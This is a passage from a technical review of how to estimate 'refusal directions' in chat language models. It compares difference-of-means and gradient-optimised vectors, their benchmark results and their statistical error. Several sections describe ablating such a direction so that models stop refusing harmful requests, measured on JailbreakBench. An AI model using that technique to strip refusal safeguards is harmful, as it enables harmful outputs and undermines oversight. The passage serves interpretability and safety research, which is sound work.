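$$L(r) = \lambda_{\text{add}}\,L_{\text{add}}(r) + \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,L_{\text{abl}}(r) + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,L_{\text{ret}}(r), \qquad \lVert r\rVert = 1.$$

The addition loss $L_{\text{add}}$ is small when adding $\alpha r$ at one layer makes the model refuse harmless prompts. The ablation loss $L_{\text{abl}}$ is small when projecting out $r$ at every layer and token stops the model refusing harmful prompts. The retain loss $L_{\text{ret}}$ penalises how much the ablation changes the model's next-token predictions on harmless prompts, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the ablation. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

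Directional ablation depends on $r$ only through $rr^{\top}$, so the ablation and retain losses are the same for $r$ and $-r$, and only the addition loss determines the sign.

Arditi and colleagues tested a finished direction with the same interventions, addition and ablation. Passing these tests is weaker evidence for an optimised direction, because gradient descent was used to find a vector that passes them. Arditi and colleagues also used the interventions to select a direction, but from only 160 candidates in Llama-3 8B, whereas a unit vector in that model has 4,095 free parameters. Testing on new prompts can show whether the vector works only on the training prompts, but not whether the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

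### What the method converges to

The difference of means can also be described as the result of an optimisation, because each class mean is the only vector that minimises the sum of squared distances to the activations in its class. A formula gives each mean directly. The loss used to find a refusal direction by gradient descent is not guaranteed to have a unique minimiser. Gradient descent ends at a vector that small changes no longer improve, and there may be many such vectors.

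Even when the minimiser is unique, it depends on the loss weights. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the model's refusal depends only on the first coordinate, and the mean shift is $(1,2)$. Put the harmless mean at the origin and the harmful mean at $(1,2)$, let $\alpha=\sqrt5$, and leave out the retain loss. For simplicity, suppose that the other two losses are linear in the first coordinate and depend only on the class means. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between $r$ and the read-out direction $(1,0)$, and let $\psi = 63.4°$ be the angle between the mean shift and the read-out direction. Addition raises the first coordinate of the harmless mean by $\sqrt5\cos\varphi$, which is largest at $\varphi=0$. Ablation changes the first coordinate of the harmful mean from 1 to

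$$\frac{\sqrt5}{2}\big(\cos\psi - \cos(2\varphi-\psi)\big),$$

which is lowest at $\varphi=\psi/2$, or 31.7°. With equal weights, the total loss is lowest at $\varphi=\psi/3$, or 21.1°. The optimised direction can therefore lie anywhere from 0° to 31.7° from the read-out direction, depending on the weights. It matches the read-out direction only if the ablation loss has no weight, and it never reaches the mean-shift direction.

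The ablation loss pulls the solution towards the mean harmful activation, including any part of it that reflects topic, so optimisation reduces the influence of topic on the estimate but does not necessarily remove it. The same formula gives zero at both $\varphi=0$ and $\varphi=\psi$, so two directions 63.4° apart can have the same average effect under ablation. Equal effects are therefore poor evidence that two estimates agree.

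In Llama-3 8B, Wollschläger and colleagues varied the relative weights of the addition and ablation losses. The effect on refusal changed little while the addition loss had between 20 and 80 per cent of the combined weight, but fell when they used only one of the losses. A vector trained only on the addition loss did particularly badly under ablation, so a direction can induce refusal without refusal depending on it. In Qwen2.5 3B, increasing the weight on the retain loss reduced side effects at first, but when the weight was very large, the search failed to find an effective direction.

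The loss can also have several good minimisers. Suppose that an early layer writes harmfulness along one direction, and a later layer copies it to an orthogonal direction, which the output depends on. Adding either direction at the early layer makes the model refuse, and ablating either one at every layer stops it refusing. The starting point may then determine which direction gradient descent finds. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction that was orthogonal to the difference of means and controlled refusal. They also found concept cones, which are sets of directions that control refusal.

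In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance falls when the best solutions are excluded. They trained vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that reinforcement learning had made better at reasoning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they trained eight sets of vectors in sequence. Each set had one vector per controlled layer, and each new vector was orthogonal to the earlier ones at its layer. The first set reached 67.5 per cent accuracy on science questions, and the eighth reached 62.0 per cent. The task was not refusal, but the result shows that finding a vector that works can be little evidence that it is the only one.

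Repeated searches can find similar directions even when the solution is not unique. Cai and colleagues obtained largely consistent directions when they changed how they trained the model being imitated or which texts they used for the imitation. Gradient descent may therefore favour one solution even when others work almost as well. The trained vectors also lay mostly outside the directions in which activations vary most, so a search confined to the leading principal components, as in Winninger's version of the Recursive Feature Machine, could miss such directions.

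Overfitting is another concern, particularly in the larger models. Wollschläger and colleagues trained on 1,184 harmful and 1,184 harmless prompts, fewer in total than the 4,095 free parameters of a direction in Llama-3 8B. But the search converged before using every prompt once, so it could not have memorised them through repetition. They used validation prompts to choose among the vectors from the last 20 training steps. The direction could still be specific to the kinds of prompts in the datasets, SALAD-Bench for harmful requests and Alpaca for harmless ones.

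### The comparison on refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues compared the two methods in seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They computed the difference of means from the same expanded dataset and chose its layer and token as Arditi and colleagues had. They trained the optimised direction at that layer. When they added it to the activations, they scaled it to the same length as the difference of means, so a difference in steering strength can't explain the results.

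Adding either direction while the models answered 128 harmless instructions induced refusal in every model, and the optimised direction did so slightly more often in most of them. Refusals were counted by searching for common refusal phrases, which somewhat favours the optimised direction because the addition loss directly rewards refusal text.

Ablating either direction had nearly the same effect on refusal. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, an automatic grader's average scores for the two methods differed by at most 2.3 points out of 100 for any model. The side effects differed more. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, ablating either direction lowered every model's accuracy, but ablating the optimised one lowered it less.

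| Model | No intervention | Difference of means ablated | Optimised direction ablated | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

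The optimised direction avoided 40 per cent of the loss on average. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of a single score can be as large as 1.7 points, and the gap of 0.3 in Qwen 2.5 3B means little on its own. All seven gaps have the same sign, however, which would happen only once in 64 times if each model were a fair coin toss. (Four of the models belong to one family, so they are not quite independent.)

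The advantage appears mostly on TruthfulQA. On three benchmarks covering science questions, mathematics and general knowledge, ablation changed scores by less than two points in 40 of 42 combinations of model, benchmark and method, so the retain loss had little damage to prevent. Some of the drop in TruthfulQA scores may be hard to separate from refusal, because the benchmark includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

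The loss does not train the optimised direction for subtraction at one layer. On this intervention, its advantage over the difference of means is small and depends on the prompts. On JailbreakBench, its effect on refusal averaged 69.9 over the seven models, compared with 65.9 for the difference of means. On two other sets of harmful requests, the gap was 1.2 and 0.2 points.

For Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues also compared how the two directions trade off appropriate refusal against over-refusal. They added each direction at strengths from zero up to the length of the difference of means, and measured refusals of harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and of harmless requests from XSTest that sound harmful. At any rate of over-refusal, the optimised direction produced at least as many refusals of harmful requests as the difference of means. This makes it the better choice for inducing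 refusal in that model, but one 2-billion-parameter model is not enough to support a general claim.

The comparison did not give the two methods equal flexibility. Both used the layer that worked best for the difference of means, which favours that method. But only the optimised direction had a loss that explicitly reduced side effects, with tunable weights. The only control on side effects for the difference of means was a limit on how much a candidate direction could change predictions on harmless prompts. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and token met that limit and also induced refusal reliably. A more even comparison would also adjust the difference of means to reduce its side effects, for example by removing the components that most affect harmless replies.

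### Agreement between the two directions and between runs

Wollschläger and colleagues do not report the cosine between the optimised direction and the difference of means, or how much the optimised direction varies between random starting points. They found a direction orthogonal to the difference of means, so a cosine of zero is possible, but they imposed orthogonality as a constraint. The gradient-based directions of Gao and colleagues and of Labunets had moderate cosines with a difference of means, but neither study optimised a direction with this loss.

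Wollschläger and colleagues reported high variance between runs when they looked for refusal directions that were also representationally independent, meaning that ablating one does not change the others' presence in the activations. They trained five candidates for each such direction and kept the one that did best on validation prompts. The extra constraint makes the search harder, so optimising a refusal direction without it may be more stable.

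The difference of means has no random starting point, so it varies only with the prompts. *RAS* (2026), a paper on measuring safety from refusal directions, built directions for a Llama model from five sets of prompts and found an average cosine of 0.94 between pairs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) resampled the prompts for Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The cosines stayed above 0.9 except in the early to middle layers of Qwen3 models with further training, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8. An optimised direction varies with the starting vector, the prompts and the order in which the search uses the prompts.

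### Trained vectors on AxBench

The gap between the methods can be much larger for concepts other than refusal. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering towards 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The concepts were things a text might mention or contain, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. Steering scores run from 0 to 2, as in the study by Xenos and colleagues, and are the harmonic mean of separate grades for concept, fluency and relevance.

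In a follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for the same concepts with three different losses. The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
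| Vector trained to predict concept texts, original study | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Vector trained to predict concept texts, follow-up | – | 0.650 |
| Vector trained on preferences relative to the original model | – | 0.192 |
| Vector trained on preferences without that reference | – | 0.720 |

For detection, the difference of means was as good as any method, with no significant gap between it, the probe and the jointly trained vector. For steering, the best trained vector scored three times as high as the difference of means, but some trained vectors scored below it, so training by gradient descent does not guarantee better steering. The result also depends on the loss and how it is applied. The original study and the follow-up both trained an added vector to make concept texts more likely, but their vectors scored 0.026 and 0.650 respectively.

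The main changes were more tuning and random steering strengths during training. Wu, Yu and colleagues did 72 tuning runs for each combination of loss and intervention type on the Gemma-2 models, but took the difference-of-means scores unchanged from AxBench. In AxBench, Wu, Arora and colleagues tuned each method separately, chose its steering strength on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. The difference of means has fewer settings to tune, so equal tuning might not have helped it much. But tuning was unequal in the follow-up, where the gap is largest.

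Rankings on AxBench can change with the effort put into a method. AxBench ranked sparse autoencoders below the difference of means for steering, but *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought sparse autoencoders close to a fine-tuning baseline by using labelled data to select features.

The training data may also have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. Another language model wrote the texts that contained a concept, while the model to be steered wrote those that did not, so the difference of means includes the difference in authorship as well as the concept. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.914. The difference of means also averaged over all the tokens of a text, although a concept may appear in only a few of them.

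Refusal studies usually avoid that dilution by using one token position, and refusal depends on what the model generates near the start of its reply. The threefold gap on AxBench is therefore unlikely to appear for refusal, where the two methods performed similarly under both addition and ablation.

### Optimising on a few examples

With only a few examples, an optimised vector may fit the wording of particular replies. A simple calculation shows how much the first step of the search can vary. Suppose that each prompt's gradient is the true average gradient plus independent noise, and that a single gradient typically has cosine $c$ with the average. The mean of $n$ gradients then has a cosine of about

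$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1/c^2-1)/n}}$$

with the true average. For $c=0.3$, one prompt gives an angle of 73°, six prompts give 52°, and 144 give 15°. Later steps can reduce the loss on the training prompts further, but they cannot supply information that those prompts lack.

A vector trained on six examples may still have an effect, because the loss may have many adequate solutions. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained their joint detection and steering vector on 6 to 144 examples, using three random seeds. At the earlier layers, scores rose with more examples and then levelled off, although the trend was less clear for detection in Gemma-2 9B. The experiment measured performance, so it does not show whether the vectors from small samples pointed in the same direction as those from large ones.

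A difference of means computed from one harmful and one harmless prompt is also a poor estimate, because it includes everything that distinguishes the two prompts. Optimisation favours components that change the model's output, so it may be better when a researcher has very few examples and needs only an effective intervention. If the goal is to identify a direction, however, using so few examples makes it harder to detect that the direction is not unique.

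### Choosing a difference of means without output tokens

The difference of means gives one vector for each layer and token, so the researcher has to choose one. Arditi and colleagues chose using the probabilities of typical refusal tokens, which works only if the researcher knows how the model begins a refusal. Optimisation also depends on the form of the reply. To reproduce the multi-dimensional version on Qwen3, Winninger had to turn off the model's thinking mode, which would have determined the first token.

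Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, choose the vector by comparing activations instead. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the mean activations on harmless and harmful validation prompts. Let $\bar a_+$ be the harmless mean after adding a candidate direction, and $\bar b_-$ the harmful mean after ablating it. COSMIC selects the candidate with the largest value of

$$\cos(\bar a_+,\bar b) + \cos(\bar a,\bar b_-).$$

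It computes these cosines over the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless activations differ most in direction. A good candidate makes the activations of harmless prompts in these layers resemble those of harmful prompts, and vice versa. Each candidate is the difference between the harmful and harmless training means at one layer and token, so adding it to the harmless mean there always gives the harmful mean. The score is therefore informative only about activations elsewhere, particularly in later layers.

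COSMIC needs no gradients and no list of refusal tokens. It uses the model's output only to exclude candidates that change next-token predictions on harmless prompts too much.

Siu and colleagues tested COSMIC on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 180 training and 100 validation prompts per class. In the seven models where selection by refusal tokens found a direction, COSMIC chose the same layer or an adjacent one, and the resulting directions usually worked about as well. In Gemma-2 27B, selection by refusal tokens found no acceptable candidate, and the direction COSMIC chose from the first layer had almost no effect on refusal.

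COSMIC also tested six models with a system prompt that told them to refuse every request, which makes refusal tokens useless for selecting a direction. When this prompt applied only to the validation data, the chosen directions induced refusal about as often as before in five of the models, but the rate fell by 24 percentage points in Llama-3.1 70B.

The results were less stable when the instruction also applied to the training prompts. The share of harmless requests refused after addition fell from 63 to 1 per cent in Qwen2.5 72B, but only from 100 to 95 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B. Under the earlier additive model, if the language model refuses all prompts in both groups, the refusal shift cancels and only the harmfulness shift remains. The results would then mean that harmfulness alone can trigger refusal in Llama but not in Qwen. This explanation is tentative because the system prompt may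 also have changed the activations in other ways.

### Choosing between the methods

The difference of means is the better starting point for detection, and for any claim about how activations differ between two groups of prompts. It takes little compute, is easy to reproduce and is hard to tune towards a desired result. Optimisation is more useful for changing the output with few side effects, or for testing whether directions that the difference of means misses can also control refusal.

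A study that optimises a direction should train it from several random starting points and report the cosine similarity of the solutions to one another and to the difference of means. If the solutions have similar losses but point in different directions, the data do not support calling any one of them *the* refusal direction.

| | Difference of means | Optimised direction |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The mean-shift direction | Any minimiser of the chosen loss, usually related to the read-out subspace |
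| Bias | Includes every average difference between the groups, such as topic | Depends on the loss weights, the steering strength and the form of the reply |
| Variance | Comes only from the prompts; cosines mostly above 0.9 on resampling | Comes from the prompts, the starting point and the order of training; unreported for refusal |
| Compute | One forward pass per prompt | Repeated forward and backward passes through the model |
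| Uniqueness | Unique for given prompts, layer and token, unless the class means coincide | Often several solutions, some of them orthogonal |
| Tuning burden | Layer, token and steering strength | Layer and strength, plus loss weights, learning rate, stopping rule and number of restarts |

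## Working out the error and the number of prompts needed

A difference of means estimated from 128 prompts per class does not point exactly along the true mean shift. A short calculation gives the size of the error and the number of prompts needed for a given accuracy.

### The error of a difference of means

Suppose a researcher draws $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts independently, and activations in both classes have covariance $\Sigma$. Each sample mean then varies around the true class mean with covariance $\Sigma/n$, so the difference of means is

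$$r = \delta + e, \qquad \mathrm{E}[e] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(e) = \frac{2}{n}\,\Sigma.$$

The part of $e$ along $\delta$ only changes the length of $r$, while the part at right angles to $\delta$ tilts it. On average, the squared length of $e$ is $\frac2n\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. If activations vary in many directions, nearly all of this length is at right angles to $\delta$. Dividing by $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ gives the squared tangent of the angle $\theta$ between the estimate and the truth:

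$$\tan^2\theta \approx \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

The dimension $d$ affects the error only through the trace. A model with 8,192 dimensions needs no more prompts than one with 4,096 if its activations have the same total variance relative to the gap between the classes.

Suppose $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is 16. With 128 prompts per class, the squared tangent is 0.25, so the angle is 26.6°. Four times as many prompts halve the tangent, which gives 14.0° at 512 prompts per class. Reaching 10° takes about 1,030 prompts per class.

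| $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ | Angle at 32 per class | Angle at 128 | Angle at 512 | Prompts per class for 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0° | 7.1° | 3.6° | 64 |
| 4 | 26.6° | 14.0° | 7.1° | 257 |
| 16 | 45.0° | 26.6° | 14.0° | 1,030 |
| 64 | 63.4° | 45.0° | 26.6° | 4,120 |

A ratio of 16 may be too pessimistic for refusal. Joad and colleagues found that directions estimated from 32 prompts per class had cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 with the direction from the full pool, which implies a ratio of 1.4 to 2.9. At those ratios, 128 prompts per class give an angle of 8° to 12°, and reaching 10° takes roughly 90 to 190 prompts per class. These figures come from one layer of one model, Gemma-2 9B, and other models and layers can be much noisier.

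A researcher can estimate the angle from activations already recorded, but has to allow for the fact that noise makes $r$ longer than $\delta$. The average of $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \frac2n\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, so putting $r$ in place of $\delta$ in the formula gives the squared sine instead of the squared tangent:

$$\sin^2\theta \approx \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{\lVert r\rVert^2},$$

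where $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance within the classes. In the illustrative case this is 0.2 at 128 prompts per class, which again means 26.6°. A value near 1 means that $r$ is almost entirely noise.

Both formulas describe a typical sample, and individual samples vary around it. For normally distributed activations, the standard deviation of the squared tangent is about $\sqrt{2/R}$ times its mean, where $R$ is the participation ratio of $\Sigma$. Reblitz-Richardson measured participation ratios of roughly 9 to 15 at the template token. With $R=10$, the standard deviation is about 45 per cent of the mean, so for a typical angle of 26.6°, one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 20° to 31°.

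### Unequal variances, unequal groups and matched pairs

If the classes have different covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ and different numbers of prompts $n_1$ and $n_0$, their contributions simply add:

$$\tan^2\theta \approx \frac{1}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)}{n_0}\right).$$

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the error depends on the two traces only through their average. For a fixed total, the best split is in proportion to the square roots of the traces. If harmless activations have four times the variance of harmful ones, this means collecting twice as many harmless prompts as harmful ones. The gain over an equal split is small. With 256 prompts in total and an average ratio of 16, the angle falls from 26.6° to 25.4°.

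A shortage of prompts in one group increases the error, even if the other group is large. Suppose a researcher finds only 32 harmless requests that the model refuses, but has an unlimited supply of harmless requests that it answers. At a ratio of 16, the angle cannot fall below 35°, because the smaller group alone adds 0.5 to its squared tangent.

A single angle can also mislead when variance differs between directions. A few coordinates of a language model's activations may be far larger than the rest. Suppose one of them accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance and none of the mean shift. Most of the error in $r$ then lies along that coordinate, and deleting it lowers the angle from 26.6° to 9°. Variance along $\delta$ barely changes the angle, since it affects only the length of $r$. The trace therefore overstates the angular error when prompts differ mainly in how harmful they are.

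Matched pairs reduce the error because subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the two prompts share. With $n$ pairs, the squared tangent is about $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_D)/(n\lVert\delta\rVert^2)$, where $\Sigma_D$ is the covariance of the paired differences. If the two activations in a pair have a correlation of 0.5 in every direction, 128 pairs are as good as 256 unpaired prompts per class.

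A contrast set needs more prompts if it contains several paraphrases or translations of each request, because these are not independent draws. If 128 prompts come in groups of four, and activations within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 51 independent prompts.

### Measuring the error by splitting the prompts

Two differences of means from separate samples have $\delta$ in common but have independent errors. Their inner product is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ on average, and each has an average squared length of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2(1+\tan^2\theta)$, so

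$$\cos(r_1, r_2) \approx \frac{1}{1+\tan^2\theta} = \cos^2\theta.$$

In the illustrative case, two estimates, each from 128 prompts per class, have a cosine of about 0.8 with each other and 0.89 with the true direction. The angle between them is 37°, larger than the 26.6° error of either one.

This makes the error measurable without knowing $\delta$. The researcher splits each class at random into halves, computes a direction from each half, and takes the cosine $c$ between them. Each half has twice the squared tangent of the full sample, so for the full sample

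$$\tan^2\theta \approx \frac12\left(\frac1c - 1\right).$$

With 128 prompts per class at a ratio of 16, the halves have a cosine of about 0.67, and the formula gives 26.6°. The value of $c$ from a single split is noisy when activations have few effective dimensions, so averaging $c$ over many splits is better.

The halves must not share prompts. If two directions were computed from separate samples of 128 harmful prompts but the same 128 harmless ones, their cosine would be 0.9 instead of 0.8, because both would contain the same error from the harmless mean. All versions of one request should also go in the same half. The within-category cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 that Joad and colleagues report are probably a little high because their samples shared prompts. Their filtered hate-speech pool had 47 prompts, so any two samples of 32 from it would share at least 17. The lowest cosine, 0.956, is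 for a pool that mixes five kinds of request, as expected, because mixing kinds adds variance within the class.

Some studies use a bootstrap instead: they draw new samples of the original size from the same prompts, with replacement. Its cosines need a different conversion, because every resample inherits the error of the original sample. The cosine between a resampled direction $r^*$ and the original is about

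$$\cos(r^*, r) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sin^2\theta}},$$

which is 0.71 even when the true class means coincide and $r$ is pure noise. Between two resampled directions it is $1/(1+\sin^2\theta)$, which is 0.5 for pure noise.

These formulas help interpret the bootstrap cosines in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, which are 0.7 to 0.8 for some layers of Qwen3 8B. If these are cosines with the original direction, the error in those layers is at least 49° and the lower values are no better than noise. If they are cosines between resamples, the error is about 30° to 41°. Even a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an error of 29° in the first case and 19° in the second. The paper describes the directions as highly stable, which is fair for most layers but not for those with cosines of 0.7 to 0.8.

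None of these checks detects bias. If every harmful prompt is about weapons, the directions estimated from the two halves both include the same difference in topic, so their cosine can be close to 1.

### The error of a subspace

Methods that return several directions take the leading eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix $M$, such as the matrix of slice means or the AGOP. Sampling error replaces $M$ with an estimate $\hat M$, whose eigenvectors point elsewhere. A theorem by Davis and Kahan from 1970 bounds how far they can move. The original bound involves a gap between true and estimated eigenvalues, which makes it awkward to apply. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that needs only the true eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of $M$. For the span of the first $k$ eigenvectors,

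$$\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert_F \le \frac{2\sqrt{k}\;\lVert\hat M - M\rVert}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}.$$

The left-hand side is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles. On the right, $\lVert\hat M - M\rVert$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error, and the denominator is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. For a single eigenvector $v_j$, the bound is $2\lVert\hat M-M\rVert$ divided by the smaller of the gaps on either side of $\lambda_j$.

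A small gap between two eigenvalues makes their eigenvectors sensitive to error, because $M$ scales both directions by nearly the same amount. If $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3$, every direction in the plane of the second and third eigenvectors is an equally good second eigenvector, and noise determines which one the computer returns. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. An error of size 0.2 that mixes the first two axes rotates the first eigenvector by 1.4°, while an error of the same size that mixes the second and third axes rotates the second eigenvector by 19°.

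The span can be stable even when the individual vectors are not. In this example, mixing the second and third axes leaves the three-dimensional subspace unchanged. With $k=3$ the gap is 1, and the theorem guarantees that no principal angle exceeds 44°. With $k=2$ the gap is 0.5, and the bound on the sine of the largest angle is above 1, so the theorem doesn't limit the angles. Reporting the three-dimensional subspace is therefore safer than reporting the two-dimensional one, and a study that reports only the second direction may not be reproducible.

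The bound is a worst case, but Yu and colleagues show that it cannot be improved much. In one of their examples with small angles, it is exactly twice the true subspace error. In another, an error in the matrix only slightly larger than half the eigenvalue gap makes the estimated subspace orthogonal to the true one. They also prove a version for the singular vectors of rectangular matrices, such as a matrix of stacked gradients or paired differences. This version uses the gap between squared singular values instead of the eigenvalue gap.

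In practice nobody knows the true gap, and the estimated gap tends to be too large. If activations have a true variance of 1 in each of ten dimensions, the eigenvalues of their covariance in a sample of 256 prompts typically spread from about 0.65 to 1.4, so a plot of them shows gaps even though the true eigenvalues are all equal.

To avoid this problem, we can split the prompts in half, estimate a subspace from each half, and compute the principal angles between the two subspaces. The angles need a baseline because even random subspaces overlap. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of an $m$-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of $k/m$. If a method searches only 11 dimensions, as Winninger's version of the Recursive Feature Machine does, two random five-dimensional subspaces have a typical cosine of 0.67.

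Sampling error can also be smaller than the error from estimating too few dimensions. Wang and colleagues prove that a single mean difference misses $r-1$ dimensions of an $r$-dimensional subspace, but they leave out sampling noise. If the estimated direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the true subspace, the squared distance between the two projection matrices is $(r-1) + 2\sin^2\theta$. For three dimensions and an angle of 26.6° this is $2 + 0.4$, so even unlimited prompts would remove only a sixth of the squared distance.

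### How many prompts the other estimators need

Estimators that use more than the class means usually need more data. When the dimension is fixed, sliced inverse regression behaves like the difference of means, and its error falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, let the dimension grow with the sample. They prove, under technical conditions, that the method is consistent (its error shrinks to zero) only if $d/n$ tends to zero. If $d/n$ tends to a positive value instead, the expected angle between the estimated and true subspaces stays above a positive limit. In their simulation of a simple linear model with 200 observations, the angle rose steadily as $d/n$ went from 0.01 to 4. With 256 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, $d/n$ is 16.

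The angle formula helps to explain why whitening makes the dimension matter. In whitened coordinates the within-class covariance is the identity matrix, whose trace is $d$, so

$$\tan^2\theta \approx \frac{2d}{n\,\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta^2 = \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the class means in within-class standard deviations. Even if $\Delta = 8$ and the researcher knows $\Sigma$ exactly, 128 prompts per class in 4,096 dimensions leave an angle of 45° in these coordinates. Estimating $\Sigma$ adds to the error. The difference of means avoids this error because it doesn't scale up the low-variance directions, so they contribute little noise.

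When only a few coordinates matter, Lin and colleagues propose ranking the coordinates by how much each one's average varies between slices, keeping the highest-ranking ones and applying sliced inverse regression to those. They prove that this method is consistent when both the directions and the covariance matrix are sparse, even if there are many more dimensions than observations. A refusal direction need not be sparse in the coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher would have to check that it is before relying on the result. Ridge regularisation is the more common remedy, but it introduces the bias described earlier.

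Using exact gradients of the model's own refusal requires far fewer prompts. If the log-odds of refusal depend on exactly $k$ directions, any $k$ linearly independent gradients span the read-out subspace, however large $d$ is. Real gradients also have many small components, so more are needed. A rule of thumb in the literature on active subspaces is to sample between 2 and 10 times $k\log d$ gradients, which for five directions and 4,096 dimensions means about 80 to 420. Directions that affect refusal on few prompts require larger samples. If a direction matters on only 2 per cent of prompts, a sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of missing it.

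Gradients of a predictor fitted to labels are much harder to obtain. Local regression is impractical in thousands of dimensions, and Pautrel and Portier tested even their faster method on real datasets with only 11 to 128 variables.

Kernel ridge regression does better than local regression, and the most precise result on it is by Zhu and colleagues. They consider a response that is a polynomial of a few projections of the data, plus noise. Fitting the whole polynomial takes about $d^{\,p^*}$ examples, where $p^*$ is its degree. The leading eigenvectors of the predictor's AGOP recover the central subspace from only

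$$n \approx d^{\,p+\delta}, \qquad 0 < \delta < 1,$$

examples, provided that the part of the polynomial of degree $p$ or less already involves every relevant direction. (In this formula $\delta$ is a number, not the mean shift.) The predictor may still be inaccurate at that point, because it has not yet learned the terms of higher degree. The proof bounds the error of the AGOP and then applies the Davis–Kahan theorem.

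The number of prompts needed is large for language models. A polynomial of degree 1 has the same gradient everywhere, so $p=1$ can be enough only for a single direction. With $d=4096$ and $\delta=0.5$, that requires about 262,000 prompts. Two or more directions require $p\ge 2$, and therefore more than 16.8 million prompts.

The theorem assumes that every coordinate of the data is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Activations are very different and vary mostly in a few directions, which probably makes the problem easier. Zhu and colleagues also got good recovery in simulations with normally distributed data and with sparse subspaces that violate one of their conditions, but only in 100 dimensions. So we can't conclude from the theorem whether the Recursive Feature Machine works on refusal with a few hundred prompts.

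| Estimator | Sample size in theory | For $d=4096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Large compared with $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ | About 1,030 per class for 10° at a ratio of 16 |
| Sliced inverse regression | Large compared with $d$ | Many times 4,096 |
| Exact gradients of refusal | A multiple of $k\log d$ | About 80 to 420 for five directions |
| AGOP of a kernel predictor, one direction | $d^{\,1+\delta}$ | About 262,000 for $\delta=0.5$ |
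| AGOP of a kernel predictor, several directions | $d^{\,2+\delta}$ or more | More than 16.8 million |

Typical refusal studies use far fewer prompts. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) follows Arditi and colleagues in using 128 training prompts per class, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* uses 450. At a ratio of 16, a difference of means computed from 450 prompts per class has an angular error of about 15°. That is too few prompts to guarantee anything about a whitened or label-based gradient estimate in the full activation space.

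### The cost of choosing the best candidate

Selecting a layer and token adds a different kind of error, because the best candidate's score tends to overestimate its true success rate. Suppose a researcher scores 160 candidates by the share of 32 validation prompts on which an intervention works, and reports the highest score. The standard error of a proportion $p$ on 32 prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/32}$, which is at most 0.088, when $p = 0.5$. The largest of 160 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.7 standard errors above their mean. If every candidate worked half the time and their scores were independent, the highest score would therefore be about 0.74 on average, which is 0.24 above the true rate.

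Real scores are correlated, because neighbouring layers give similar directions and every candidate is scored on the same 32 prompts. A correlation of $\rho$ between all pairs multiplies the excess by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 0.12. The excess also shrinks when a few candidates are clearly better than the rest, since luck then has less influence on which one is selected.

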